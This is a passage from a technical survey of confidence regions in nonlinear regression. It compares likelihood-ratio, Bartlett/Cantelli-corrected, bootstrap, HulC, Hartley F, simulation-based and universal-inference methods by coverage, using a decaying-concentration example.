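with the same F as in the ellipsoid. It is exact for linear models with normal errors. Vugrin, Swiler and Roberts, in *Confidence region estimation techniques for nonlinear regression*, compared the methods on one synthetic problem and two groundwater models. The F-based and likelihood-based regions were similar to each other but differed from the linear approximation.

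Analysts use the profile likelihood to get an interval for a single parameter. They fix the parameter at one value, refit all the others, record the best fit, and repeat this for other values of the parameter. The interval contains the values where Λ is below 3.84. Deville (2024), in *Profile Likelihood via Optimisation and Differential Equations*, describes an equivalent calculation that finds the smallest and largest values of the parameter for which the likelihood is high enough. The 3.84 threshold is only for one parameter at a time. Using it for two parameters jointly gives 85% coverage even in a linear model.

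Sometimes the profile never reaches the threshold in one direction. The interval is then infinite, and the parameter is called practically non-identifiable. In *A mechanistic quantitative systems pharmacology framework for glucosamine sulfate in knee osteoarthritis*, the estimate of one drug effect lay on its physiological upper bound of 1.0, and the profile was flat down to 0.5, where the search stopped, so the lower end of the interval reflects the search range rather than the data. Wilks' theorem also may not apply when an estimate lies on a boundary.

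### What a change of coordinates cannot affect

A parameter value fits the data equally well whether the technician writes it as a removal rate θ or a time constant 1/θ. The likelihood-ratio region for one therefore converts exactly into the region for the other, whereas symmetric intervals in different coordinates led to different verdicts on θ ≤ 3. Pazman (1992), in *A Classification of Nonlinear Regression Models and Parameter Confidence Regions*, also notes that the region is exact whenever the intrinsic curvature is zero everywhere, because some choice of coordinates then makes the model linear. Parameter-effects curvature, the main cause of the ellipsoid's failures, therefore doesn't make the likelihood-ratio region less reliable, but intrinsic curvature, boundaries and loss of identifiability still can.

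Moderate intrinsic curvature reduces coverage only slightly. Suppose a sensor measures the cosine and the sine of an unknown angle, once each, with normal noise of known standard deviation 0.5. The predictions trace a circle of radius 1, and the intrinsic curvature is 0.5, just below the Bates–Watts cutoff of 0.51. The nominal 95% region contains the true angle about 94% of the time.

Coverage can be far worse when distant parameter values give similar predictions. Take the model sin(θx), measured at four irregular times with known noise, and let the frequency θ be any number. Some very high frequency will fit any four measurements between −1 and 1 almost perfectly, so S(θ̂) is nearly zero. Λ(θ*) is then the entire sum of squared errors divided by σ², which has four degrees of freedom instead of one. Coverage at the 3.84 threshold is 57%, and it falls to 5% with ten measurements. This happens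 because the data don't identify θ, and limiting the frequency would fix it.

### Beale's case for approximate regions

Exact regions for nonlinear models existed by 1960. Pazman describes one kind, which contains every θ whose residuals y − f(θ) have a small projection onto the tangent plane at θ. At θ* the residuals are the errors and the plane is fixed, so the projection has an exact chi-square distribution, however curved the model. But the projection is zero wherever the gradient of S is zero, so the region contains every interior local minimum and maximum of S, however badly those values fit. If the analyst also estimates σ from the remaining residuals at each θ, the noise estimate is largest where the fit is worst, which enlarges the implausible parts of the region. Pazman calls the region exact but does not recommend it.

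In *Confidence Regions in Nonlinear Estimation* (1960), Beale argued that likelihood-ratio regions were preferable to any exact regions then known, provided the model was only moderately nonlinear. Beale proposed a numerical measure of nonlinearity to check this condition and, for doubtful cases, multiplied the threshold by a factor that depends on the intrinsic curvature. Hamilton and colleagues later corrected the region's shape instead. The uncorrected region is approximately a sphere on the tangent plane. They used a quadratic approximation to the surface to turn this sphere into an ellipsoid, which the analyst maps back into parameter values.

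Both corrections are approximations, and *Non-linearity measures* (1975) reports that Guttman and Meeter had found severely nonlinear cases where Beale's measures gave the wrong indication. Gallant reproduces two models that Guttman and Meeter used as near-extremes of nonlinearity. In both, substance A turns into B at rate θ₁ and B turns into C at rate θ₂, with true rates of 1.4 and 0.4 and twelve measurements. Measuring B gives a nearly linear model, while measuring C gives an extremely nonlinear one. The formula for C stays the same when the two rates are swapped, so the surface of predictions folds back on itself where the rates are equal.

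Beale's preference suits a scientist who wants a region of plausible values, but a verifier has less reason to share it. Implausible values in an exact region can make the verifier refuse to certify a safe system, but they do not raise the probability of a false certificate above the stated level.

### Tests on 19 published models

*Likelihood-ratio test statistic for the finite-sample case* (Tönsing, Steiert and colleagues, 2023) tests Wilks' approximation on 19 published differential-equation models. Sixteen describe signalling or gene regulation in cells, two describe infectious diseases and one describes oxygen in the human brain. They range from a model with 5 parameters and 14 data points to one with nearly 200 parameters and 1,141 data points.

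For each model, they treated the published fit as the truth and simulated 500 data sets with the original experimental design and noise. They fitted each data set with all parameters free, then refitted it once for each parameter, with that parameter fixed at its true value. The difference between the original fit and each refit is Λ, which should follow the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The calculations took about 250,000 hours of processor time.

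They examined more than 750 parameters (the paper gives both 768 and 784). Only 16.6% had a distribution that matched the chi-square law. For another 35%, any mismatch was conservative, making the intervals too wide. The rest had intervals that were too narrow at some or all confidence levels. At the 95% level alone, about 41% matched, but about half had intervals that were too narrow. Agreement was generally worse at higher confidence levels.

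Parameters that describe the noise fared worst, probably in part because maximum likelihood underestimates noise. In a linear model with n data points and p parameters, its estimate of σ² averages (n − p)/n times the true value. With five data points per parameter, a typical ratio for these 19 models, the estimate is 20% too low on average.

Intervals were anti-conservative more often for identifiable parameters, whose intervals are finite, than for practically non-identifiable ones. This is worse for verification than the opposite pattern would be, because finite intervals are the most likely to yield certificates.

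These figures show how many intervals fall short but not the size of the shortfall. Most deviations were small, and the largest were mainly conservative. In the influenza model, which had 14 data points, the intervals for practically every parameter were anti-conservative, and simulating more measurement times corrected the coverage for all five. In two other models, some parameters still deviated with the added times.

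Tönsing and colleagues explain the deviations using the surface of predictions. Simulated data sets scatter around the true point on this surface, and fitting moves each one to the nearest point on the surface.

- If the surface is nearly flat, Λ follows the chi-square law.
- If another part of the surface passes close by, some data sets lie nearer to it. The best fit then improves more than it could on a flat surface, Λ(θ*) is larger, and the interval is anti-conservative. The sine model is an extreme case.
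- If the true point is at an edge of the surface, all data sets beyond the edge have their best fit at the true point, so Λ(θ*) is zero and the interval is conservative. An exponential decay has such an edge at zero. Sharp bends have a similar effect.

They illustrated this with a curve that has one parameter and two measurements, but did not trace the failures in the 19 models to particular shapes. Apart from noise parameters, they found no property of a model or parameter that predicts whether the asymptotic threshold will work.

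### Bartlett's and Cantelli's thresholds

A chi-square variable with p degrees of freedom has mean p. In 1937 Maurice Bartlett proposed dividing Λ by E(Λ)/p so that its mean is also p. For the angle sensor, the mean of Λ(θ*) is 1.09. Dividing by 1.09 is equivalent to raising the threshold from 3.84 to 4.19, which increases coverage from about 94% to 95.0%.

The error in the chi-square approximation to the likelihood-ratio statistic's distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size, according to *Bartlett corrections in beta regression models* (2015). A Bartlett correction reduces the error to order n^(−3/2), according to *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters* (2018). The correction improves the approximation but is still asymptotic, so it does not guarantee accuracy when n is small.

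The angle sensor is an easy case because the mean of Λ(θ*) is the same for every angle. In most models, this mean depends on the unknown θ*. The formula for the mean involves moments of the likelihood's derivatives up to fourth order, and *Bartlett and Bartlett-type corrections in heteroscedastic symmetric nonlinear regression models* (2020) notes that statisticians have to derive it separately for each model. *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters* suggests simulation when no simple formula exists.

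Tönsing and colleagues knew of no formula for differential-equation models, so they tried 600 correction factors on their simulated statistics to find the one at which about 95% of the parameters were not anti-conservative. The resulting threshold was 7.56 for all parameters together and 18.5 for noise parameters, and it ranged from 3.9 to 18.5 across individual models. Such a threshold still leaves about one parameter in twenty anti-conservative on the models used to choose it, and a new model could need a higher one.

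They recommend a threshold of 7.16 instead of 3.84, which they derive from Cantelli's inequality. For any random variable X with mean μ and variance v, and any a > 0,

P(X ≥ μ + a) ≤ v/(a² + v).

With the chi-square values μ = 1 and v = 2, the right side of the inequality equals 5% when a² = 38, which gives a threshold of 1 + √38 ≈ 7.16. For published intervals based on a threshold of 3.84, the suggested confidence level is about 80% instead of 95%.

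If the chi-square law held, the new threshold of 7.16 would give 99.3% coverage and, in a linear model, intervals 37% wider. This leaves room for moderate deviations from the law, and in the 19 models about 95% of the parameters were then at least conservative. But Cantelli's inequality requires the actual mean and variance of Λ(θ*), which are guaranteed to match the chi-square values only in the limit. For the sine model with ten measurements, the mean is 10 instead of 1, and coverage at the new threshold is 29%. Noise parameters also remained a problem. The threshold is a sensible default for reporting uncertainty, but it gives no finite-sample guarantee.

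### Later corrections and simulations

*Random-effects meta-analysis via generalized linear mixed models* (2025) applies a Bartlett correction to profile likelihoods that combine as few as five medical studies. Because the exact correction is hard to compute, the method uses one from a simpler normal model. It still depends on asymptotic normality within each study. For models with constrained parameters, *Simultaneous Frequentist Calibration of Confidence Regions for Multiple Functionals* (2025) calibrates the threshold for the likelihood-ratio statistic to the statistic's actual distribution. If the calibration is exact, the region has its nominal coverage.

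The uncorrected profile interval often does well in simple problems. *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* simulated 5,000 data sets from a differential-equation model with two unknown rates, known noise and 16 measurement times. Coverage for the two rates was 95.2% and 94.6%. In *State Space Modeling of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process with Measurement Error* (2026), the profile interval for one parameter of a randomly fluctuating process had between 93% and 96.5% coverage at sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. The interval based on asymptotic normality had only 82% coverage at 500 and 86% at 1,000.

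The second study used 200 simulated data sets per sample size, which is too few to detect small shortfalls. *Typed Transverse Momentum Parton distribution function computations* (2026), a particle physics paper, illustrates the problem with a nominal 95% region that contained the true parameters in 184 of 200 simulations, or 92%. If true coverage were 95%, 16 or more misses would occur about one time in twenty. A linear version of the calculation missed in the same 16 simulations, so the particular noise samples were enough to explain the shortfall.

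### The decaying concentration again

For the four measurements after two hours, the likelihood-ratio region has a finite-sample guarantee because the model's intrinsic curvature is zero. With θ restricted to non-negative values, the region's coverage at θ* = 1.5 is 96.7%, compared with 75% for the ellipsoid.

Let z be the error of the observed mean, in standard errors, and let d be the distance from the observed mean to the nearest concentration that the model allows, in the same units. Then

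Λ(θ*) = z² − d².

The statistic never exceeds z², which is at most 3.84 with probability 95%, so coverage is at least 95% for every θ*. At θ* = 1.5, the region excludes θ* if z is above 1.96 or below −2.43, which happens in 2.5% and 0.8% of data sets, respectively. For very large θ*, the exclusions caused by low z disappear and coverage approaches 97.5%.

With an observed mean of 0.05, the likelihood-ratio region is the same as the exact interval. The two differ when the observed mean is negative. At a mean of −0.12, the exact interval is empty, while the likelihood-ratio region is [1.68, ∞). If θ* = 3.5, the likelihood-ratio region leads to a false certificate that θ ≤ 3 in 2.3% of data sets, compared with 4.7% for the exact interval and 24% for the ellipsoid.

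The guarantee depends on knowing the noise level and taking all measurements at the same time. Adding measurements at a second time would turn the line of predictions into a curve, so the proof would no longer apply.

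## Does the bootstrap give a finite-sample guarantee?

The ellipsoid relies on a normal approximation and the likelihood-ratio region on a chi-square threshold. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, replaces both with a simulated distribution. It is often more accurate, but the usual versions still have only an asymptotic guarantee. A few related methods have finite-sample guarantees under specific conditions.

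### Simulating from the fitted model

For a nonlinear regression, the procedure is:

1. Fit the model to get θ̂.
2. Create a new data set by adding artificial noise to the fitted predictions: y_i* = f(x_i, θ̂) + ε_i*.
3. Refit the model to the new data to get θ̂*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times or more.

The scatter of θ̂* around θ̂ then stands in for the unknown scatter of θ̂ around θ*. The main versions differ in where the artificial noise comes from:

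- The parametric bootstrap draws it from an assumed distribution, such as a normal with the estimated variance.
- The residual bootstrap draws it with replacement from the centred residuals y_i − f(x_i, θ̂), which assumes that all errors have the same distribution.
- The wild bootstrap leaves each residual at its own x_i and multiplies it by a random factor, such as +1 or −1, so the noise level can vary with x.

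The parametric bootstrap performs worst when the assumed noise distribution is wrong. *The wild bootstrap for multilevel models* (2015) reports low coverage for the parametric bootstrap and good coverage for the residual bootstrap in simulations with skewed errors. According to *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021), the wild bootstrap assumes symmetric errors.

The percentile interval runs from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of θ̂*. The studentised (percentile-t) interval instead uses simulated values of t* = (θ̂* − θ̂)/se*, where se* is the standard error computed from the simulated data. If q₁ and q₂ are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of t*, the interval runs from θ̂ − q₂ se to θ̂ − q₁ se. For a joint region, the analyst can simulate the likelihood-ratio statistic and use its 95% quantile as the threshold.

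In the decay example with four measurements and an observed mean of 0.05, the parametric bootstrap draws new means from a normal distribution with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.05. About 16% of them are negative and give no finite estimate. If the analyst counts these as infinite, the percentile interval is [0.96, ∞), the same as the exact interval. If the program silently drops the failed fits, the results are quite different:

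| Interval | 95% range for θ | Coverage at θ* = 1.5 | False certificates of θ ≤ 3 at θ* = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 0.52 to 2.48 | 75% | 24% |
| Percentile, failed fits dropped | 0.94 to 2.74 | 81% | 31% |
| Studentised, failed fits dropped | 1.31 to 3.18 | 57% | 15% |
| Exact | 0.96 to ∞ | 95% | 4.7% |

As before, a data set with no estimate counts as a miss for the first three. The studentised interval has the best large-sample theory of the three approximations but the worst coverage at θ* = 1.5. A low simulated mean raises both θ̂* and its standard error, so t* cannot be very large, and the lower end of the interval is never more than 0.18 below the estimate. With 400 measurements and the same observed mean, both bootstrap intervals agree with the exact one to within 0.01.

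### What the theory promises

A bootstrap is consistent if the simulated distribution approaches the statistic's true limiting distribution as n grows. Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, notes that this holds for maximum-likelihood and similar estimators under the usual conditions. For averages, Enno Mammen proved that the bootstrap is consistent exactly when the standardised average is asymptotically normal. Consistency alone therefore doesn't justify using the bootstrap for averages in any case where the asymptotic ellipsoid is invalid.

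As the sample size n grows, the coverage error of a Wald interval usually shrinks like 1/√n, while that of a suitable bootstrap interval, such as the studentised one, shrinks like 1/n. The improvement matters most for one-sided bounds, where the Wald interval's errors in the two tails cannot offset each other. But an error of order 1/n is only guaranteed to be at most c/n for some constant c once n is large enough, and the theory does not specify c or how large n must be.

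The simulation runs at θ̂, but coverage depends on how the statistic behaves at θ*. Simulating more data sets reduces the random error of the simulation but not this discrepancy, which disappears only if the statistic has the same distribution at every θ. This holds for the angle sensor, where symmetry makes the likelihood-ratio statistic behave identically at every angle, so simulating at the wrong angle still gives the right threshold. In general, the analyst can avoid the problem by simulating at each candidate parameter instead of at the estimate, but this takes much more computation.

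### Failures that more data do not cure

Sometimes the discrepancy persists no matter how large n is. Horowitz gives the example of a mean μ that cannot be negative, estimated from n measurements with standard deviation 1. The estimate is m = max(0, ȳ), where ȳ is the sample average. If μ = 0, the scaled error √n(m − μ) is zero half the time and positive otherwise.

Suppose ȳ is 1/√n, which is one standard error above zero. The bootstrap then draws averages centred on 1/√n, and about 16% of them are negative. The lowest value of the simulated error √n(m* − m) is therefore −1, which occurs 16% of the time, whereas the lowest value of the true error is 0, which occurs 50% of the time. Since √n ȳ has the same standard normal distribution for every n, this mismatch is just as likely with a million measurements as with ten. The same problem arises for the tank when its contaminant concentration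 is close to zero.

Horowitz also lists weak instruments, an economic form of weak identification, among the settings where the bootstrap misleads.

### Counting the nuisance noise twice

*Bootstrap Likelihood Ratio Tests* (Tuvaandorj, 2026) explains when bootstrapped likelihood-ratio tests fail and how to repair many of them. In the tank model θ₁ exp(−θ₂x), suppose the removal rate θ₂ is the quantity of interest and the starting concentration θ₁ is a nuisance parameter. To test a candidate value of θ₂, the analyst fixes it, estimates θ₁, simulates data from this restricted fit and compares the observed likelihood-ratio statistic with the simulated ones. If the candidate is true, the simulation uses the correct θ₂ but still relies on an estimate of θ₁.

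The bootstrap can still be consistent when the parameters are not identified. If several parameter values give the same distribution, the restricted estimate may not converge to any one of them, but the simulated data depend only on the fitted distribution, which does converge. Tuvaandorj proves that the bootstrap is consistent if the full model extends the restricted one in directions that do not depend on the nuisance parameters. This condition holds when testing whether a regression needs an extra nonlinear term. In a Gaussian large-sample limit, the bootstrap is consistent if and only if the likelihood-ratio statistic is independent of the nuisance score, the part of the data that determines the nuisance estimate.

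Testing a value of θ₂ can violate this condition, because θ₁ controls how much the data reveal about θ₂. Let h be the true θ₁ divided by its standard error. The restricted fit estimates it as h + Z, where Z is standard normal. The observed likelihood-ratio statistic is then approximately

T(h + Z, W),

where W is the part of the noise that does not affect the nuisance estimate. The bootstrap starts from the estimate h + Z and adds fresh noise of both kinds, so it simulates

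T(h + Z + Z*, W*).

The bootstrap includes the nuisance noise twice, once from fitting the parameters and again from drawing the bootstrap sample. If θ₁ is many standard errors from zero, this hardly matters, because the statistic no longer depends on its first argument. If θ₁ is within a few standard errors of zero, the bootstrap gives the wrong distribution for the statistic. Collecting more data does not help if h, the value of θ₁ measured in standard errors, remains small, because the error in estimating h always has standard deviation 1.

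Tuvaandorj's method keeps only the simulated data sets whose restricted fit matches the observed one. The first argument is then h + Z, as in the real data, and only W* varies. Exact matches practically never occur with continuous data, so the procedure weights each simulated data set by how close its restricted fit is to the observed one. The p-value is the weighted share of simulated statistics at least as large as the observed statistic. The rejection rate of this conditional bootstrap tends to the nominal rate whether or not the ordinary bootstrap is consistent. Under regularity conditions, no other critical value based on the restricted fit achieves this for a given statistic at all nearby nuisance values.

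This is still an asymptotic result. The proof shows that a suitable rule exists for how closely the fits must match, but does not provide one. Tuvaandorj recommends trying two settings and considers the weighting practical for conditioning on up to three parameters. The theory does not cover dependent data or nuisance parameters on a boundary.

The double counting can also have a mild effect. In a model of a medical or economic treatment with two outcomes, Tuvaandorj calculated the limiting error rate of the nominal 5% bootstrap test across 32 designs with weak identification. The rate ranged from 2.3% to 5.4%, so the inconsistency mostly made the test too cautious. There is no general reason to expect an error this small, or in this direction, in another model.

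### An exact conditional test

For one class of models, conditioning gives an exact test at every sample size. The model must be a linear regression plus a term g(x; π)β, where g is a known function with an unknown parameter π, and the errors must be independent and normal with equal variance. The tank model qualifies, with θ₁ as β and θ₂ as π. To test a candidate θ₂:

1. Regress the measurements on exp(−θ₂x_i), and record the fitted values and the length of the residual vector.
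2. Draw n standard normal numbers, compute their residuals from the same regression and rescale these to the recorded length. Add them to the fitted values to form a simulated data set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are B simulated data sets, and compute the likelihood-ratio statistic for each one and for the real data.
4. If k simulated statistics are at least as large as the real one, reject the candidate when (1 + k)/(B + 1) ≤ 0.05.

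Every simulated data set has the same restricted fit and the same residual variance as the real one. Once θ₂ is fixed, the model is linear, and the direction of its residual vector is uniformly distributed whatever θ₁ and σ are. So if the candidate is true, the real data set is statistically indistinguishable from the simulated ones. The error rate is at most 5% for any n large enough to leave residuals, even if θ₁ is zero. It is exactly 5% if B + 1 is a multiple of 20 and ties have probability zero.

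Inverting this test gives a region for θ₂ alone. An engineer who needs both parameters can run the test at the 2.5% level and, for each accepted θ₂, compute the ordinary 97.5% Student interval for θ₁. The resulting set of pairs misses the true pair with probability at most 5%.

Tuvaandorj applied the exact test to US government bond yields at 17 maturities in each of 192 months between 1985 and 2000. The model describes the yield curve with several terms, one of which has an unknown decay rate and a coefficient that may be zero. In 94 of the months, an exact test found no significant evidence of this term, so the data for those months provide little information about its decay rate.

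| Method | Accepts the whole permitted range in those 94 months | Coverage in simulations of all 192 months |
|---|---|---|
| Exact conditional test | 74% | 95.0% |
| Exact test using only the residuals | 64% | 95.0% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 77% | 94.7% |
| Chi-square threshold | 32% | 87.2% |
| Wald interval | 2% | 76.0% |

The ordinary bootstrap performs almost as well as the exact tests, but no theorem guarantees this. The chi-square and Wald regions are small where the data carry little information about the parameters, and they exclude the true values too often.

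Weak identification does not explain the whole shortfall in coverage. Tuvaandorj repeated the simulations for another decay rate. The coefficients of its terms are typically 34 times the residual standard deviation, yet coverage was still 91.2% with the chi-square threshold and 81.4% for the Wald interval, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary bootstrap.

Exactness depends on the noise assumption. When the simulated errors were correlated across maturities, the conditional regions for the weakly identified rate contained the true value 97.4% of the time. Tuvaandorj attributes this conservative coverage to the particular data set and does not claim that the test is robust to correlation in general.

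### The multiplier bootstrap's error bound

Some results bound the bootstrap's coverage error at finite n. *Bootstrap confidence sets under model misspecification* (Spokoiny and Zhilova, 2014) analyses the multiplier bootstrap, which keeps the data fixed and multiplies each observation's contribution to the log-likelihood by a random weight with mean 1 and variance 1. The method then computes how far the maximum of the weighted log-likelihood lies above its value at θ̂. Repeating this with new weights gives a threshold for the likelihood-ratio region.

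For independent, identically distributed observations and p parameters, they prove that the region's coverage differs from the nominal level by at most

C((p + x)³/n)^(1/8),

where x typically grows like log n. Even with C = 1 and x = 0, guaranteeing an error of at most one percentage point for two parameters would take 8 × 10¹⁶ observations. For a single parameter the bound improves to C(1 + x)/√n, which under the same generous assumptions requires 10,000. Moreover, C depends on the tails of the noise and the shape of the expected log-likelihood around the unknown θ*, so an engineer cannot calculate it from the data. Spokoiny and Zhilova themselves call the general bound mainly theoretical.

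The method performs far better than the bound suggests, though its coverage depends on the choice of weights. In the paper's simulations of a linear regression with 50 observations and ten parameters, nominal 95% regions had 95.0% coverage with normal weights. Coverage fell to 82.7% with exponential weights, whose tails are slightly too heavy for the theorem to apply. With one parameter, coverage was 94.5% for normal weights and 94.2% for exponential weights.

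### HulC

*The HulC* (Kuchibhotla, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2021) splits the data into B separate batches, estimates the parameter from each and reports the interval from the smallest estimate to the largest, without any simulation. The interval misses θ* only if all B estimates fall on the same side of it. If each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the probability of a miss is 2 × (1/2)^B, which is 6.25% for five batches and 3.1% for six. Using five batches with probability 60% and six otherwise makes the probability of a miss exactly 5%, provided no estimate ever equals θ*.

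The guarantee holds at every sample size and does not require a known variance or a normal distribution. It depends on the median bias Δ, the amount by which the probability of falling on one side of θ* can exceed one half. With a known bound on Δ, the probability of a miss is at most

(1/2 − Δ)^B + (1/2 + Δ)^B,

and the analyst can choose B to make this small enough. If Δ is 0.1 but the analyst assumes zero, the nominal 95% interval can miss 7.3% of the time. (A simplified bound in the paper gives 5.75% for this case, which is too low.)

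HulC works well in the decay example. Suppose the technician takes six measurements after two hours and computes a removal rate from each, counting a non-positive measurement as an infinite rate. The computed rate is too low when the measurement is above the true concentration and too high when it is below. So if the errors have median zero, the estimated rates have zero median bias, however strongly the exponential distorts them. The interval from the smallest to the largest rate covers θ* at least 96.9% of the time. It is often infinite, as any valid interval must be in this example.

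For several parameters, HulC can return a box, which is a convenient shape for a verifier. With two parameters and no median bias, seven batches are enough for 95% joint coverage. However, Kuchibhotla and colleagues report that for a single parameter with approximately normal estimates, the HulC interval is about 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as the Wald interval for error rates between 20% and 1%.

In most nonlinear models, the median bias is unknown. It usually tends to zero as the batches grow, and a small bias then has little effect on HulC's coverage, particularly at high confidence levels, because the excess miss probability is proportional to the nominal error rate and to the square of the median bias. But the batch size at which the bias becomes negligible depends on the unknown distribution, and splitting 40 measurements seven ways leaves fewer than six for each fit. If the true parameter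 is on a boundary, all the estimates may fall on one side of it, and then no number of batches gives the required coverage. The adaptive version of HulC estimates the median bias from the data, so its guarantee is again asymptotic.

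## Which regions are valid at any sample size when the noise distribution is known?

At the true parameter, the residuals y_i − f(x_i, θ*) are the measurement errors, however nonlinear the model is. If the distribution of these errors is known, an analyst can test any candidate θ by checking whether its residuals are consistent with that distribution, without linearizing the model. Three constructions do this in different ways.

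### Hartley's F region

In 1964 H. O. Hartley published an exact region for normal errors with equal but unknown variance. Write r(θ) for the vector of n residuals at θ. For each θ, choose a k-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional data space without looking at the measurements, and let P be the projection onto it. The region contains every θ with

(‖P r(θ)‖²/k) / (‖(I − P) r(θ)‖²/(n − k)) ≤ F,

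where F is the 95% quantile of the F distribution with k and n − k degrees of freedom.

At θ*, the residual vector equals the noise vector. Independent normal errors with equal variance have the same distribution in every direction, so their projections onto two perpendicular subspaces are independent. The squared lengths of these projections are σ² times chi-square variables with k and n − k degrees of freedom. The unknown σ² cancels in the ratio, which therefore follows the F distribution exactly. For the four measurements after two hours, projecting onto the vectors with equal entries gives Student's interval for the concentration, which is then converted into a range for θ.

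The choice of subspace does not affect coverage, but it largely determines the region's size. At a wrong θ, the residuals are the noise plus the shift f(θ*) − f(θ). Any part of the shift inside the subspace increases the numerator and helps to reject θ, while any part outside increases the denominator and makes rejection harder. When θ is near θ*, the shift lies almost entirely in the tangent plane at θ, so Guseo proposed in 1983 using that plane as the subspace, with k equal to the number of parameters.

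With this choice, Hartley's region is the exact region that Pazman describes. It contains every stationary point of S(θ), including any poor local minima.

Suppose the tank's starting concentration is 1 and the technician measures 0.60, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.15 after one, two, three and four hours, with σ unknown. The best fit is θ̂ = 0.50. The 95% region consists of the rates from 0.46 to 0.53 and all rates above 1.81. At 1.81 the sum of squares is more than 600 times its minimum, but much of the misfit lies outside the tangent direction, and the test counts that part as noise.

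A limit on the noise can remove the false part. If the instrument's specification guarantees σ ≤ 0.1, S(θ*) is at most 0.111 with probability at least 97.5%. The values of θ that satisfy S(θ) ≤ 0.111 and lie in the 97.5% F region form the interval from 0.45 to 0.55. Coverage is still at least 95%, since each condition fails at θ* with probability at most 2.5%.

In *Comparison of exact and approximate simultaneous confidence regions in nonlinear regression models*, Furlan and Mortarino compared the exact tangent-plane region with the usual ellipsoid on 27 years of Austrian solar heating capacity and 35 years of Algerian gas production. In a six-parameter model of the solar data, the ellipsoid lay almost entirely inside the exact region but filled only a third of it. For the gas data, the ellipsoid contained 6% of the exact region.

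Furlan and Mortarino also simulated coverage, which fell for both regions as the noise grew, though less for the exact one. The theorem rules out such a fall for independent normal errors with equal variance, so the simulation must have departed from the theorem's conditions in some way that they do not explain.

### Simulating at every candidate value

Hartley's ratio has a known distribution, but most statistics for nonlinear models do not. The analyst can still find the distribution by simulation, but must simulate at each candidate θ, not only at the estimate. This approach is based on test inversion, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1937. Meyer Dwass in 1957 and George Barnard in 1963 introduced tests that need only a finite number of simulations, and Jean-Marie Dufour later extended them to models with nuisance parameters.

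Choose any statistic T that is large when the data fit θ badly, such as the likelihood-ratio statistic Λ(θ). Simulate B data sets from the model at θ, compute T for each, and let k be the number of simulated values at least as large as the real one. As in the exact conditional test, the p-value is

p(θ) = (1 + k)/(B + 1),

and the 95% region contains every θ with p(θ) > 0.05.

If θ is the true parameter, the real data set and the simulated ones are B + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so the real statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 statistics. With B = 19, the test rejects θ only if the real statistic is the largest of the 20, which happens with probability exactly 1/20 if ties are impossible. More simulations make the region smaller on average and less dependent on the random draws, but they are not needed for coverage.

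The fitting program also does not have to find the global minimum. A search that stops too early defines a different statistic T, but the ranking argument still applies as long as the program processes real and simulated data identically. The argument would fail if the search started from a hand-tuned value only for the real data. The analyst may also reuse the same simulated noise at every θ, which makes the region's boundary smoother.

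In the sine model with unlimited frequency and ten measurements, the chi-square threshold of 3.84 gave 5% coverage. Simulation at the true frequency would give a threshold of about 18.3 and restore 95% coverage, though the region would contain infinitely many frequencies.

Gary Feldman and Robert Cousins proposed one version in 1998 for small signals near a physical boundary, and physicists call it the Feldman–Cousins method. It uses the likelihood ratio between the candidate and the best-fitting physically possible value, with a separate threshold for each candidate. For the four measurements after two hours with σ = 0.1, the threshold is 3.84 at θ = 0.5, 3.31 at θ = 1.5 and 2.71 for very large θ. The Feldman–Cousins region has exactly 95% coverage, whereas the chi-square threshold of 3.84 is too high near the boundary and gave 96.7% coverage at θ* = 1.5.

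With an observed mean of −0.12, the earlier exact interval was empty, whereas the Feldman–Cousins region is [1.83, ∞). It cannot be empty, because values close to the best allowed fit always have a ratio near 1. The lower thresholds also lead to more certificates, both true and false:

| Threshold | Certifies θ ≤ 3 when θ* = 1.5 (true) | Certifies θ ≤ 3 when θ* = 3.5 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, 3.84 | 16% | 2.3% |
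| Feldman–Cousins | 24% | 4.7% |

Nuisance parameters increase the computation needed for simulation. In the tank model with unknown σ, the p-value of a candidate (θ₁, θ₂) depends on the σ used in the simulation. To be safe, the test uses the largest p-value over all admissible σ, which is at least as large as the one at the true σ. It then rejects the true parameters at most 5% of the time, and usually less. With a 100 × 100 grid of candidates, 20 values of σ and 999 simulated data sets for each combination, the calculation takes about 200 million fits. A coarse search over σ can also miss the maximum, which makes the region too small. Simulating only at the best-fitting σ takes much less computation, but the guarantee is then only asymptotic, as with the bootstrap.

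Some statistics avoid the problem because their distribution is free of nuisance parameters. Gutjahr and Bornkamp (2015), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests for a Dose-Response Effect using Multiple Nonlinear Regression Models*, test whether a drug has any effect when the response is α + βg(dose; γ) plus normal errors with standard deviation σ. If β = 0, the centred data, scaled to length 1, are uniformly distributed on a sphere, whatever α and σ are. The likelihood-ratio statistic measures how close the data lie to the curve that the model traces on the sphere as γ varies. The p-value is therefore the share of the sphere that is at least as close to the curve as the data are. Gutjahr and Bornkamp compute this share numerically, without refitting the model. They also construct a model whose curve comes arbitrarily close to every point on the sphere, so a test with a chi-square threshold always rejects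 the hypothesis of no effect, even when it is true.

When a statistic's distribution is too hard to simulate, a bound on the statistic can still give a valid region. Gao and Li (2026), in *Single-Network Finite-Sample Inference in Strategic Network Formation Models*, study networks in which each link can depend on all the others. At the true parameter, their statistic never exceeds another that depends only on known characteristics and independent random shocks, so they simulate that one to get the threshold. The region is valid for any number of people, but in their baseline simulations the version with a fully specified shock distribution covered the true parameter every time, which suggests that the bound is conservative.

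### Universal inference

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, replaced simulation with a threshold that works for any model with a computable likelihood. Split the data into two parts without looking at the measured values. Use one part to compute an estimate θ̂₁ by any method. Then compute the likelihood L₀ on the held-out part and keep every θ with

L₀(θ̂₁)/L₀(θ) ≤ 1/α.

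For a 95% region, α is 0.05, so the region contains all parameter values whose held-out likelihood is at least one-twentieth of the estimate's.

To prove coverage, treat θ̂₁ as fixed, since it does not depend on the held-out data. If θ* generated those data, the expected value of the ratio at θ* is

∫ [L₀(θ̂₁)/L₀(θ*)] L₀(θ*) dy ≤ ∫ L₀(θ̂₁) dy = 1.

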